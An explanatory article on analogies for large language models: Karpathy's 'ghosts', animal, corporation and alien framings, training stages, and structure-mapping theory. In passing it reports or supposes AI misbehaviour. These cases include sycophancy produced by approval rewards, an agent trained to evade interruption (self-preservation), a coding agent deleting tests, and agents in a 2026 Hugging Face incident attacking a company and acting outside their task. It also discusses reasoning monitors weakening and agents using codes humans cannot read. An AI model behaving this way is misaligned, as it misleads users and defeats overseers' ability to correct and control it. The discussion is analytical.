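# Analogies and Names for Large Language Models as a New Kind of Intelligence

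## How language models are made and why people reach for analogies

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant or agent. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People usually explain what a model is by comparing it with something they know better, such as a person, an animal, a library or an actor. Some researchers think these comparisons mislead because the models are a new kind of intelligence that needs new analogies and names. The best-known statement of this view came in 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, called the models "ghosts". To judge any of these comparisons, readers need to know something about how developers make the models and how analogies work.

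### From human text to an assistant

The developers of a language model write a training procedure instead of writing the model's instructions directly, as they would for ordinary software. The procedure sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how the layers of such a network come to represent patterns that nobody coded by hand. Developers therefore cannot tell from their own code what the finished model will do, which is a large part of why they and other people turn to analogies.

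Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability close to one gives a penalty near zero, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any sort of document but does not yet behave as an assistant.

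Most companies publish little about these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI has described all of them for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to train the model on long documents. The second batch deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model learned from more than text that people happened to leave on the internet.

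Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes the model's behaviour. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that the objective is still next-token prediction, so only the training data has changed. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A shortcut called direct preference optimization drops the second network and trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

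The most recent stage to become standard is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes a generator that produces attempts at each task and a trainer that updates the weights from those attempts. Developers discard tasks that the model already solves nearly every time, since it has little left to learn from them. No human example has to show the route to the answer, so the model is no longer formed only by imitating people. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, explains that models came to break problems into intermediate steps and go back over mistakes because these strategies earned reward, and that nobody knew beforehand which strategies would work best for a language model.

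The shares of training taken up by pretraining and post-training depend on the measure used. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens of post-training, under one per cent of the total. But post-training took about 9 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their larger model, partly because they ran each step several times with different settings. Olmo 3 is also small compared with the leading commercial systems. Karpathy wrote that in 2025 the large laboratories moved computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If he is right, the Olmo figures understate how much post-training shapes the models that most people use.

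A single name can also cover several training histories. The Olmo team used one base model to make a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, another that answers briefly, and a set of research models that went straight to reinforcement learning. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, and then trained one model to reproduce what the experts do, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Analogies that give a language model a childhood and an education don't fit either case well.

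### Fixed weights and a limited context

After training, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Every conversation starts from the same weights, and nothing a user types changes them. During a conversation, the model can also draw on its context: the instructions, the user's messages, any documents supplied, and the text the model has produced so far. The context has a maximum length, about 65,000 tokens for Olmo 3 and a million for DeepSeek-V4.

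In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy also likened the knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. He said a model's answer to a question about a book will be roughly correct, but much better if the chapter is pasted into the context. Patel said that a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has room for about 0.07 bits per training token, while each token in the context takes up about 320 kilobytes of temporary storage, around 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space, not what the model retains.

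Models do adapt within the context. A model given a few solved examples will often continue the pattern on a new one, which researchers call in-context learning. Developers also let agents keep notes in text files and load them again at the next session. The agent then appears to remember, but the memory is in the file and the weights have not changed. An analogy to a person or a pet will mislead anyone who doesn't know this, because learning changes the person, who doesn't need to reread a file the next day.

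### What an analogy carries over

The psychologist Dedre Gentner distinguished analogy from mere likeness in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which defines an analogy as an assertion that a structure of relations from one domain also applies in another. The familiar domain is the source (Gentner calls it the "base") and the unfamiliar one is the target. A listener pairs objects in the source with objects in the target, then carries over relations, which link two or more objects, where possible, while leaving out attributes, which describe a single object. People favour relations that belong to a connected system, held together by higher-order relations such as cause.

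In an analogy between birds and planes, the bird is the source, the plane is the target, and the bird's wing corresponds to the plane's wing. Feathers and warm blood are attributes, so nobody expects a plane to have them. The analogy instead carries over a causal chain, in which air moving past the wing produces lift and enough lift holds the body up. Someone who knows that a gliding bird drops when it slows too far can correctly infer that a plane does too. They might also infer that planes must flap their wings, since flapping drives a bird forward, but this is false because an engine drives the plane.

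Gentner's own example shows why some relations cross and others do not. In the comparison of the atom with the solar system, the sun is hotter than a planet and also more massive, yet people carry over only the difference in mass. Mass belongs to a system with distance, attraction and revolution:

F = G·m₁m₂/R² = m₁a₁ = m₂a₂

Here F is the force between the two bodies, G the gravitational constant, R the distance between them, and m and a the mass and acceleration of each. The lighter body accelerates more, which is why the planet goes round the sun. A law of the same form applies to the atom, with electric charges in place of masses in the expression for the force, and neither law includes temperature.

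A list of differences therefore does little to weaken an analogy. Batteries and reservoirs differ in size, shape and substance, but the comparison holds because both store energy and release it to drive something else. Pointing out that a language model has no fur or cells doesn't refute the animal analogy, but showing that the causes of animal behaviour have no counterpart in the model would. Karpathy raises this second kind of objection.

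People are more likely to think of an analogy when two things resemble each other on the surface than when only their underlying relations match. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment in which participants had to argue a case by comparing it with films they had seen. Seventy per cent used the relevant film when the case resembled it on the surface, and 30 per cent when only the underlying relations matched. A chatbot answers in fluent sentences and says "I", so surface resemblance would bring a human speaker to mind first, whether or not the underlying relations match.

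### Prediction and explanation after the fact

Gentner calls the conclusions that an analogy suggests about its target "candidate inferences", and she stresses that they are not guaranteed to be true. They must be consistent with the rest of the mapping and with what people already know about the target. An account that someone puts together after seeing the result can easily pass both checks.

Language models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry", and people who already know this can make nearly any analogy fit. They could say that a ghost made from documents has read about words without ever spelling them aloud, that an alien mind divides language differently from ours, or that a text-prediction tool was never meant for counting. All three explanations sound reasonable, but the failure gives no reason to prefer one, because people came up with them already knowing the result. Someone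 who specifies the task and the expected result beforehand makes a prediction that can still turn out wrong. Such a prediction helps to choose between analogies only where they lead to different expectations.

People can use the same comparison to explain or to predict. When Karpathy spoke of hazy recollection and working memory, he was explaining behaviour he had already seen. A user can make a prediction by applying the comparison to an unfamiliar model and an obscure book, and writing down the expected result before asking the model.

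### Karpathy's proposal

Karpathy was using the vocabulary by June 2025, when the programmer Simon Willison quoted him on the psychology of "people spirits". He made the full argument on 1 October in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), a response to Patel's interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wants machines that learn from their own experience throughout, as he believes animals do, without first imitating human text. Karpathy replied that evolution gives animals a starting point. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which he thinks no creature could learn from scratch in that time. Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they have the internet's documents, so he called pretraining "our crappy evolution". He called the resulting models ghosts, meaning imperfect replicas statistically distilled from what people have written.

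Karpathy repeated the argument to Patel in the interview published on 17 October. Fortune (2025) called the interview widely shared and gave most prominence to his view that human-level general AI was at least a decade off. On 18 October, Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, singled out the passage about ghosts.

Patel objected to the comparison with evolution. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass on a way of learning and leave most knowledge to be acquired in life, whereas pretraining passes on the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that this was a fair point but said that pretraining both teaches the model facts and forms the internal machinery for in-context learning. In terms of structure mapping, evolution and pretraining are alike in that each is a long outer process that prepares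 for later learning, but what they pass on matches only in part.

The third text, *The space of minds* (Karpathy, 2025), dated 29 November, is the shortest and most ambitious. It contrasts the pressures that formed animals with those that form language models, calls the models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, and ends with a claim about the people who study them. Together, the three texts make three separate claims.

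One idea is that language models are a different kind of intelligence. Karpathy points to the material they run on, their learning algorithm, their fixed weights and, above all, their training objective. In the October post, he thought further training might make language models, which he calls ghosts, more like animals, or that the two might stay different, as planes and birds have. "Kind" here refers to a different starting point and different pressures, and someone could accept every fact he lists and still decline to call the result a new kind of mind.

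Another claim is that the models need a name of their own, because they have absorbed so much human writing that the difference is easy to miss. He isn't committed to a particular word ("ghosts/spirits or whatever"). This claim is separate from whether the models really are new, since a new name could help or mislead people either way.

Karpathy's last claim is that people who build good "internal models" of this intelligence will reason about it better now and predict its future features, while others will go on wrongly thinking of it as an animal. By "internal models" he means people's mental models, not representations inside the network. The claim is close to a truism if a good mental model just means one that yields good predictions. It is more substantive if it means that people who think of language models as ghosts forecast more accurately than people who think of them as animals,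 or than people who use no analogy but have long practice with the models. Testing this would require collecting forecasts from each group before the results were in and then scoring them. Karpathy gives reasons to expect a difference, but his post includes no such comparison.

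## Reasoning from training pressures to traits

Karpathy expects language models to differ from animals because, he argues, you can infer a good deal about a mind from what it was optimised for. Optimisation here means trying many small changes and keeping those that do better on some measure. Natural selection does this with genes, where the measure is how many descendants an animal leaves, and training does it with a network's weights, where the measure is a penalty or a reward. Traits that improve the measure build up over time, so someone who knows the measure should be able to predict some of them. Traits that make no difference to it appear only by chance or as side effects.

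Karpathy ranks the objective above the material and the learning algorithm because, as he wrote in his November post, it "dictates asymptotics". He seems to mean that the material and algorithm affect how fast and how well a system learns, while the objective determines where it ends up if it learns for long enough.

### Karpathy's two lists

The November post compares the pressures on animals with those on language models. An animal must keep its body alive in a dangerous physical world, and Karpathy connects this with a continuous sense of self, a drive to keep the body's condition steady, and self-preservation. It also has to reproduce, which should favour drives for power, status and dominance, along with built-in reactions such as fear, anger and disgust. He expects animals' brains to devote much of their capacity to reading emotions, forming bonds and working out what others know, because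 animals live among allies and rivals. He also expects curiosity, fun, play and an internal model of the world, because animals have to balance trying new things against using what already works.

This list describes people and other social mammals better than it describes animals in general. Most octopuses live alone, and few people would say that jellyfish play. Karpathy is contrasting language models with the kind of animal readers know best.

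For language models, Karpathy begins with the imitation of text. Most of the information that sets the weights comes from predicting what people wrote, so he expects a "shape shifter" that can imitate any part of its training data. The same model can continue a contract, a recipe or a family quarrel. He treats this imitation as the original behaviour and all later training as an addition to it.

Reinforcement learning rewards the model for solving huge numbers of problems, and Karpathy expects this to produce an urge to guess the task behind the prompt and how to get the reward. In a coding exercise, for example, a model that correctly guesses what the hidden tests check can get a higher reward than one that only follows the wording of the request. If this tendency persists after training, the model will also look for a hidden test in requests that don't have one.

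The third pressure is user approval. Companies show different versions of a model to different groups of users and keep the version that brings more people back each day. Karpathy expects this to produce a model that "deeply craves an upvote". He calls the trait sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate.

His last item is jaggedness, meaning very uneven ability, which he attributes to the absence of a pressure that animals face. Animals must handle many kinds of task at once, including competing with rivals and escaping predators that exploit any weakness, and failure at any one of them can be fatal. For a language model, failing a task "does not mean death", so it can fail to count the letters in "strawberry" and carry on.

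The need to survive puts most of the pressure on an animal's worst skill, whereas developers and their algorithms can neglect a model's worst skill when the goal is a high average score. Suppose an animal must get past ten dangers and has a 99 per cent chance with each of nine but only a 50 per cent chance with the tenth. It survives all ten about 46 per cent of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.5), and raising the weak skill to 99 per cent would nearly double that, to 90 per cent. For a model with the same success rates on ten kinds of task, the same improvement would raise the average score only from 94 to 99 per cent.

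Karpathy has since qualified this account. In his December review, he granted that human intelligence is jagged too, in a different pattern. In an April talk, recorded in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he also gave more weight to developers' choices, saying that models do best on tasks that a program can check and that laboratories care about. His example was chess, at which OpenAI's GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy believes this happened largely because OpenAI had added a great deal of chess to the training data, though some people attribute it to a general gain in ability.

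The change makes the explanation more convincing but harder to use. Anyone can know that a language model doesn't die when it fails, but predicting where a particular model will be weak requires knowing what its developers put into its training, and most developers don't publish this. Karpathy advised exploring each model, since it comes without a manual.

### A worked case of flattery

User approval is the pressure whose effect is easiest to calculate, because reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical form. Developers usually want a model to earn more reward without drifting far from the model they started with, so training aims to maximise:

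average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) is the trained model's probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained probabilities have moved from the starting ones. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. β sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward.

At the best possible balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This means that r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where r(y) is the reward for answer y, must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives:

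π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The trained probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β.

Suppose a user shows a model a weak poem, and the model can only praise it or describe its faults. As an illustration, say the two answers start out equally likely, praise earns 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of praise by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises praise from 50 per cent of replies to 88 per cent.

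A slight preference for flattery among raters is enough to produce that reward. In the most common kind of reward model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. A gap of 0.2 means that raters choose the praise 55 per cent of the time. Training on that reward has led the model to give praise in 88 per cent of its replies.

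Other values give different results. With β at 0.5, praise ends at 60 per cent, and with β at 0.05 it ends at 98 per cent. If the starting model praised weak poems only one time in a hundred, the original reward gap and β would raise this to about seven in a hundred. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however much reward it would earn. We can therefore predict the direction of the change from the pressure alone, but predicting its size also requires the reward gap, β and the starting probabilities.

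The formula describes an ideal endpoint that real training only approaches. It also omits the comparisons between versions that Karpathy mentions, in which a company chooses among finished models without adjusting the probability of each answer. It predicts how often flattery appears without any term for wanting, so Karpathy's word "craves" adds a motive that the formula does not require.

### The space of possible minds

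Karpathy opens the November post by calling animal intelligence a single point, or "a little cloud", in a large space of intelligences. The idea of a space of minds goes back to the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes the minds that have evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial intelligence that people might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and concludes that the number of possible minds is infinite.

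Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used the same picture in 2008 to warn against expecting an artificial mind to have human motives merely because every mind people have met so far had them. The more possible minds there are, the more chances there are for a statement about all minds to be false. The warning applies equally to expecting an artificial mind to lack human motives, since a large space contains minds of both sorts. We can't tell from the size of the space where language models fall within it.

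Sloman later drew a distinction that bears directly on Karpathy's inference, between the space of possible designs and what he called "niche space", the space of possible sets of requirements. He proposed studying how the two map onto each other, but did not expect any niche to have one right design. He pointed out that biological diversity shows many designs can succeed in different ways, so comparing them means weighing trade-offs.

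Karpathy infers what a language model will be like from what its training demands, but the same pressure can produce different traits. Animals under pressure from predators have variously become fast, well hidden, poisonous or armoured. A biologist who knew only that predators were common could rule out a slow, conspicuous animal with no defences, but could not say which of the other designs would appear. Similarly, a model under pressure to win users' approval could flatter them or be right, and which works better depends on whether users can check the answer. A more careful version of Karpathy's prediction would be that models flatter most where users cannot easily tell a good answer from a pleasing one.

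Sloman also expected both spaces to contain sharp breaks. Karpathy suggested that further training might gradually make language models more like animals, but if Sloman is right, a gradual route may not exist.

### Learning from experience or from human text

Karpathy wrote about ghosts in response to a dispute over whether human text is the right place to start. Sutton's position rests partly on his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, where he argued that in the history of AI, methods that improve with more computation, such as search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Many researchers took the essay as support for training ever larger language models. Sutton rejected that reading in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, because the models depend on a finite stock of text that people wrote.

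Sutton's main complaint was that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. Patel replied that a model can predict how a user will respond when asked. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said it would not be surprised if the user did something else, since it makes no adjustment when the prediction fails. This is fair for a finished assistant with fixed weights, but less so for pretraining, where the next token in a recorded conversation often belongs to the other speaker and a wrong guess does change the weights. Even then, the model only observes a conversation it had no part in, and for Sutton learning from experience means acting and seeing what follows.

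Sutton also denied that language models have goals. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he does not count next-token prediction as a goal because predicting tokens does not influence them. Patel objected that models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, but he thought the physical world was different because the consequences of an action there have to be learned. His concession matters for predicting traits because reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training. The argument that language models lack goals because they only predict text applies to base models and becomes weaker with each later stage of training.

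Sutton said that no animal learns by supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct output. He cited infants, who wave their arms and move their eyes without any examples to copy, and squirrels, which learn about the world without being taught. Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that nobody could work it out alone, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to trial and error.

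Karpathy agrees that animals do without supervised learning. The closest thing he can think of is an adult guiding a child's hand to use a spoon. But he denies that animals show how much a system can learn from experience alone, and he gives the example of a newborn zebra. If the foal began like an untrained reinforcement learner, it would twitch its muscles at random and get nowhere. He thinks much of what people call learning in young animals is the maturing of a brain that evolution had already prepared. The other standard example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games, but Karpathy sets it aside because Go is a simple, closed world. He therefore defends pretraining as a crude stand-in for evolution.

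Others have defended the use of human text on practical grounds. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, accepts Sutton's account of babies and animals but objects that learning everything from scratch would require an enormous amount of computation. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. Both arguments are about how to build capable systems, so Sutton could accept them and still be right about what those systems lack.

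By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. In Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company they had founded, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they use huge amounts of computation but the supply of text eventually limits them. He described their command of language as an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Javed said he had no objection to any amount of pretraining and that the real disagreement was over models that stop learning once people use them. Karpathy shares much of this concern. In his own interview with Patel, he listed the lack of continual learning among the reasons agents could not yet do an employee's job.

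Sutton and Karpathy both infer what a system will be like from how it learned. Sutton's reasoning leads to the fairly definite expectation that a model with fixed weights will do badly on whatever is peculiar to one workplace or client, because nobody could have included that in its training. Notes and documents in the context can supply some of this information, so the expectation applies to what they don't cover.

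They also differ over human intelligence. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding it. Karpathy told Patel that he doubts people use reinforcement learning much for problem-solving, as opposed to motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with Karpathy in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, and treats people as learning from reward, but in a smarter way than pure reinforcement learning. He says this view helps him better predict himself and others. If he is right, task rewards belong on both of Karpathy's lists, which makes the lists more alike.

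### Where the inference can fail

Similar demands can produce similar traits even when the processes behind them have little in common. Sharks, dolphins and submarines all have tapered bodies because that shape reduces drag in water, although sharks descend from fish, dolphins descend from land mammals and engineers design submarines.

The same could happen with traits that Karpathy attributes only to animals. He says the ability to work out what others know comes from social life. Suppose a story has Anna put her keys in a drawer and leave the room, and her brother then moves them to a shelf without her seeing. To predict where the story says Anna will look, a model has to keep what she believes separate from what is true. Next-token prediction rewards this even though the model has no tribe or coalition. Karpathy told Patel that he keeps finding "surprising analogies" between language models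 and people, given that nobody was trying to build a human brain. Researchers have also compared the internal representations of different systems, which is a more direct way to look for such convergence.

A model can also acquire human traits through imitation. Frightened, ambitious and jealous people wrote much of the training text, and a model that predicts their writing well must be able to reproduce how they plead, bargain and compete. It might therefore write a moving request not to be switched off even though nothing threatened it during training. An actor can do the same without being afraid, so the words alone are weak evidence that the model has the trait they express. Stronger evidence would be a tendency that persists across the characters the model plays and affects its actions as well as its writing. In the formula for the flattery case, human text supplies the starting probabilities,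 so a human tendency that further training neither rewards nor penalises keeps its starting probability.

Self-preservation could also arise from the pursuit of goals, without evolution or imitation. Suppose a developer gives an agent a reward of 1 for finishing a long task and 0 otherwise, and someone interrupts half of the attempts. An agent that always finishes unless interrupted averages 0.5. An agent that evades every interruption but fails for other reasons one time in ten averages 0.9, so training favours evasion even if the agent has no fear of death. For this to happen, the agent must either meet interruptions in training that it can evade or carry over a similar habit from other tasks, and the developer must fail to penalise evasion. Only experiments can show how far real models have developed this tendency, but the absence of natural selection does not rule it out.

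Some traits have causes that a list of pressures leaves out. Karpathy uses the strawberry error as an example of a failure that carries no risk of death, but a more direct explanation is that models receive text as tokens rather than letter by letter. By April 2026, according to Karpathy, developers had fixed the error, although failure still carried no risk of death for the models. In his newer example, leading models asked whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away might advise walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

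Flattery and miscounted letters don't test the lists, because users knew about both before Karpathy published the lists in November 2025. He came closer to a forecast in the April talk, when he said that yelling at language models will make them work neither better nor worse because they are not animal intelligences. But his first pressure is to imitate human writing, in which people answer angry messages differently from calm ones, so a model could well do the same. Someone could derive either result from the lists, so neither would count for or against them until Karpathy said which pressure should have the stronger effect.

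In the same talk, he said he did not know whether the framework had "direct practical power" and called it a little philosophical. He recommended being suspicious of the system and learning from experience how it behaves. Of the traits on his list, sycophancy is the best supported by the argument, because the reward for approval is known and the steps from reward to behaviour can be written down. The absence of animal drives is the least supported, since both imitation and goal-directed training could put some of those drives back.

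### Corporations as an earlier non-animal intelligence

One objection to Karpathy's description of language models as humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence is that people have lived with another kind, corporations, for centuries. The science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to the Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig in December 2017. According to Boing Boing's (2017) summary, he sees them as machines that people designed to pursue one kind of growth above any moral consideration. He suggests that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fears about the companies they nominally control. *The Handover* (2023), by the political theorist David Runciman, makes the related argument that states and corporations are artificial agents that people created and then allowed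 to run much of their lives.

A corporation meets several of the conditions that Karpathy uses to set language models apart. It has no body or childhood, it can outlive everyone who works for it, and competition for profit shapes it more than sexual selection does. If meeting these conditions is enough to make something a non-animal intelligence, corporations were non-animal intelligences before language models existed.

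The obvious reply is that corporations are made of people. Before computers, everything a company observed or concluded had to pass through somebody's brain. Its employees brought their fears and loyalties to work, and could refuse an order or resign. On this view, a corporation is a way of organising animal intelligence.

Pointing to the parts does not settle the matter, because brains are made of cells and no single cell can think. A company can also pursue a policy that none of its staff would have chosen alone. But the comparison is limited, because employees, unlike cells, can understand what their company is doing. Language models also depend on people, who wrote the training text and rated the answers, but a trained model can produce a reply without any person taking part. A nineteenth-century railway company could not work without people, so Karpathy's "first" is defensible if he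 means the first intelligence of such breadth to work without human brains inside it.

The corporate example is more useful as a test of reasoning from pressures to traits. Companies often resist being closed down, although natural selection gave them no survival instinct. One explanation is that a company has to exist to make a profit. Another is that its managers and workers want to keep their jobs, so the resistance comes from human motives. The same two explanations could apply to a language model that resists being switched off. The behaviour alone doesn't show which is correct in either case, though with a company an investigator can at least interview the staff and read the minutes.

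## Alien minds and first contact

Karpathy called language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence. Science fiction uses that phrase for a meeting with beings from another planet, who share no history with people and whose signals have to be deciphered. Other writers had already suggested that AI could stand for "alien intelligence", including Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, in *The Inevitable* (2016) and the historian Yuval Noah Harari in *Nexus* (2024). Kelly welcomed the difference, because machines that think in unfamiliar ways might find things that people miss. Harari warned that people might be unable to understand the decisions such machines make.

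### Four meanings of "alien"

People who call a language model alien may be referring to its origin and abilities, its goals, the ideas it produces, or the concepts it uses. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, separate these meanings and point out that only the last involves thoughts people cannot have. A model could play chess better than anyone, pursue an aim its developers never intended and propose an experiment nobody had considered, and people could still understand all of it.

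In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed", because training produces a system too complex to describe in full. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain. He concludes that the result is "not directly comparable" to human intelligence. Because its abilities are so uneven, a model could become very useful or very dangerous while still lacking many human abilities. Each time models overtake people on another measure, it gets harder to say how capable they are.

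Pachocki also concludes that because a model comes from a different process, its developers cannot assume it will extend human principles to new situations as a person would. His example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

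The example fits his argument but does not establish it. He says the results of this kind of training depend on how many situations it covers, so the agents may have had more practice at leaving people alone. Humans also keep some rules while breaking others. To show that the origin matters, researchers would need to teach people and models the same principle from the same examples and find that they extend it differently.

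A model with familiar abilities could still have strange goals. A coding agent that aims only to make the tests pass might delete the tests. This aim is easy to describe, even though it seems odd to have. Pierucci and colleagues include the shoggoth, an alien creature behind a friendly mask, in this category. The image suggests that a model has its own aims beneath the character it plays.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, give the word a meaning that they can measure. For them, a research idea is alien if it makes sense in the light of existing work but nobody in the field is likely to propose it. They reduced 16,068 papers on language models to 273 recurring ideas about method. One small network learned which ideas tend to occur together in a paper, which they call coherence. Another learned which combinations resemble the past work of a group of authors,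 which they call availability. They then scored every possible set of three ideas, S:

F(S) = (1 − β) × C(S) + β × U(S)

C is coherence and U is unavailability, the negative of availability, both rescaled so they can be compared. β ranges from 0 to 1. The sets most like existing papers score highest when β is 0, and those furthest from anyone's past work score highest when it is 1, though these often don't make sense.

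To test the score, they rebuilt it using only papers from before 2025 and ranked all 1,143,135 possible sets of three ideas. With β at 0, the top 10,000 contained 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, against about 21 expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 combined three ideas that had never shared a paper before. Raising β to 0.4 cut the total to 453 but increased the new combinations to 40, about 3.2 times the number expected by chance. At 0.9, the top 10,000 contained none of the 2025 combinations. Moving moderately away from what researchers usually do therefore helped to find new work. The most alien combinations did not appear in papers within a year, which may mean that they need longer or that they are bad ideas.

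In this sense, the leading language models were rather ordinary. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a new and feasible combination 300 times, and the answers had only as much variety as about 57 completely different ideas. Asking for all 300 at once raised the figure to 198, while the team's own method reached 225. Claude and Google's Gemini both repeatedly produced ideas about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Ten human raters gave Claude's ideas and the alien ones the same average score for quality, though they saw only ten of each. Two of the researchers also founded a company that sells research tools of this kind. Left alone, a language model mostly produces ideas that its human sources would have thought of anyway. The unusual ideas came from a search that deliberately moved away from human habits, though it could only recombine ideas from human papers.

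*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) distinguishes a "cultural alien", a system whose proposals are unfamiliar but still make sense to scientists, from a "cognitive" alien, whose predictions no human scientist could understand or represent. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether language models are already partly cognitive aliens. They coined "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept.

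### Mapping first contact onto language models

In Gentner's terms, the source of the first-contact analogy is people meeting visitors from elsewhere, and the target is people meeting language models. The visitors correspond to the models, their signals to the models' output, and the people deciphering the signals to users and researchers. The analogy carries a causal chain over from the source to the target. The visitors don't have our kind of body or our history, so they may not share the assumptions that let people understand one another from a few words. Anyone who reads their signals as if a person had sent them may therefore badly misread them. Since such mistakes could be harmful, people should be cautious until they have learned to read the signals properly.

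This is good advice for anyone who gives a language model a test designed for people. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories about characters with false beliefs. Tomer Ullman then altered small details of the stories without changing the inference they required, and performance fell sharply. A test that works on children relies on assumptions about how children solve it. A model might reach the same answers from patterns in its training text, which almost certainly contained such stories. Later models may well handle the altered stories, but a pass would still need the same scrutiny.

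The first problem with the alien analogy is that language models share a history with us. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote a few months after ChatGPT's release that it was as if a "space alien" had appeared and could communicate "in an eerily human way". A real alien would have no reason to be eerily human. Karpathy calls the contact "muddled and confusing" because the models were trained on what people had made. People might not understand an alien at all, but they understand a chatbot's words at once and are likely to assume too much about what produced them.

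Because the models use human language, investigators can also read some of their reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models write out intermediate steps as they work, and the company tries not to train those steps directly, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in them. Monitors can then check the steps for signs of trouble. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, because the models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, manage their own reasoning better, and can do more without writing anything down. His alien mind would be closer to the science-fiction kind if people could no longer read its reasoning.

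Agents that mostly talk to each other might also drift away from human language. After looking at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicts in *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026) that people will enter parts of the internet and find "a hundred thousand aliens" conversing in languages humans don't understand. Some laboratory work supports this possibility. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which cooperating agents invented codes that worked almost perfectly but that people could hardly interpret. In other experiments they cite, agents began with human language but departed from it once they were rewarded only for success at the task.

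The best-documented case so far, the Hugging Face incident, looks different. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. The research organisation METR investigated with some 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the amount of material made it harder to work out what had happened. That many messages can be hard to follow even without an alien language, as with a large company's email.

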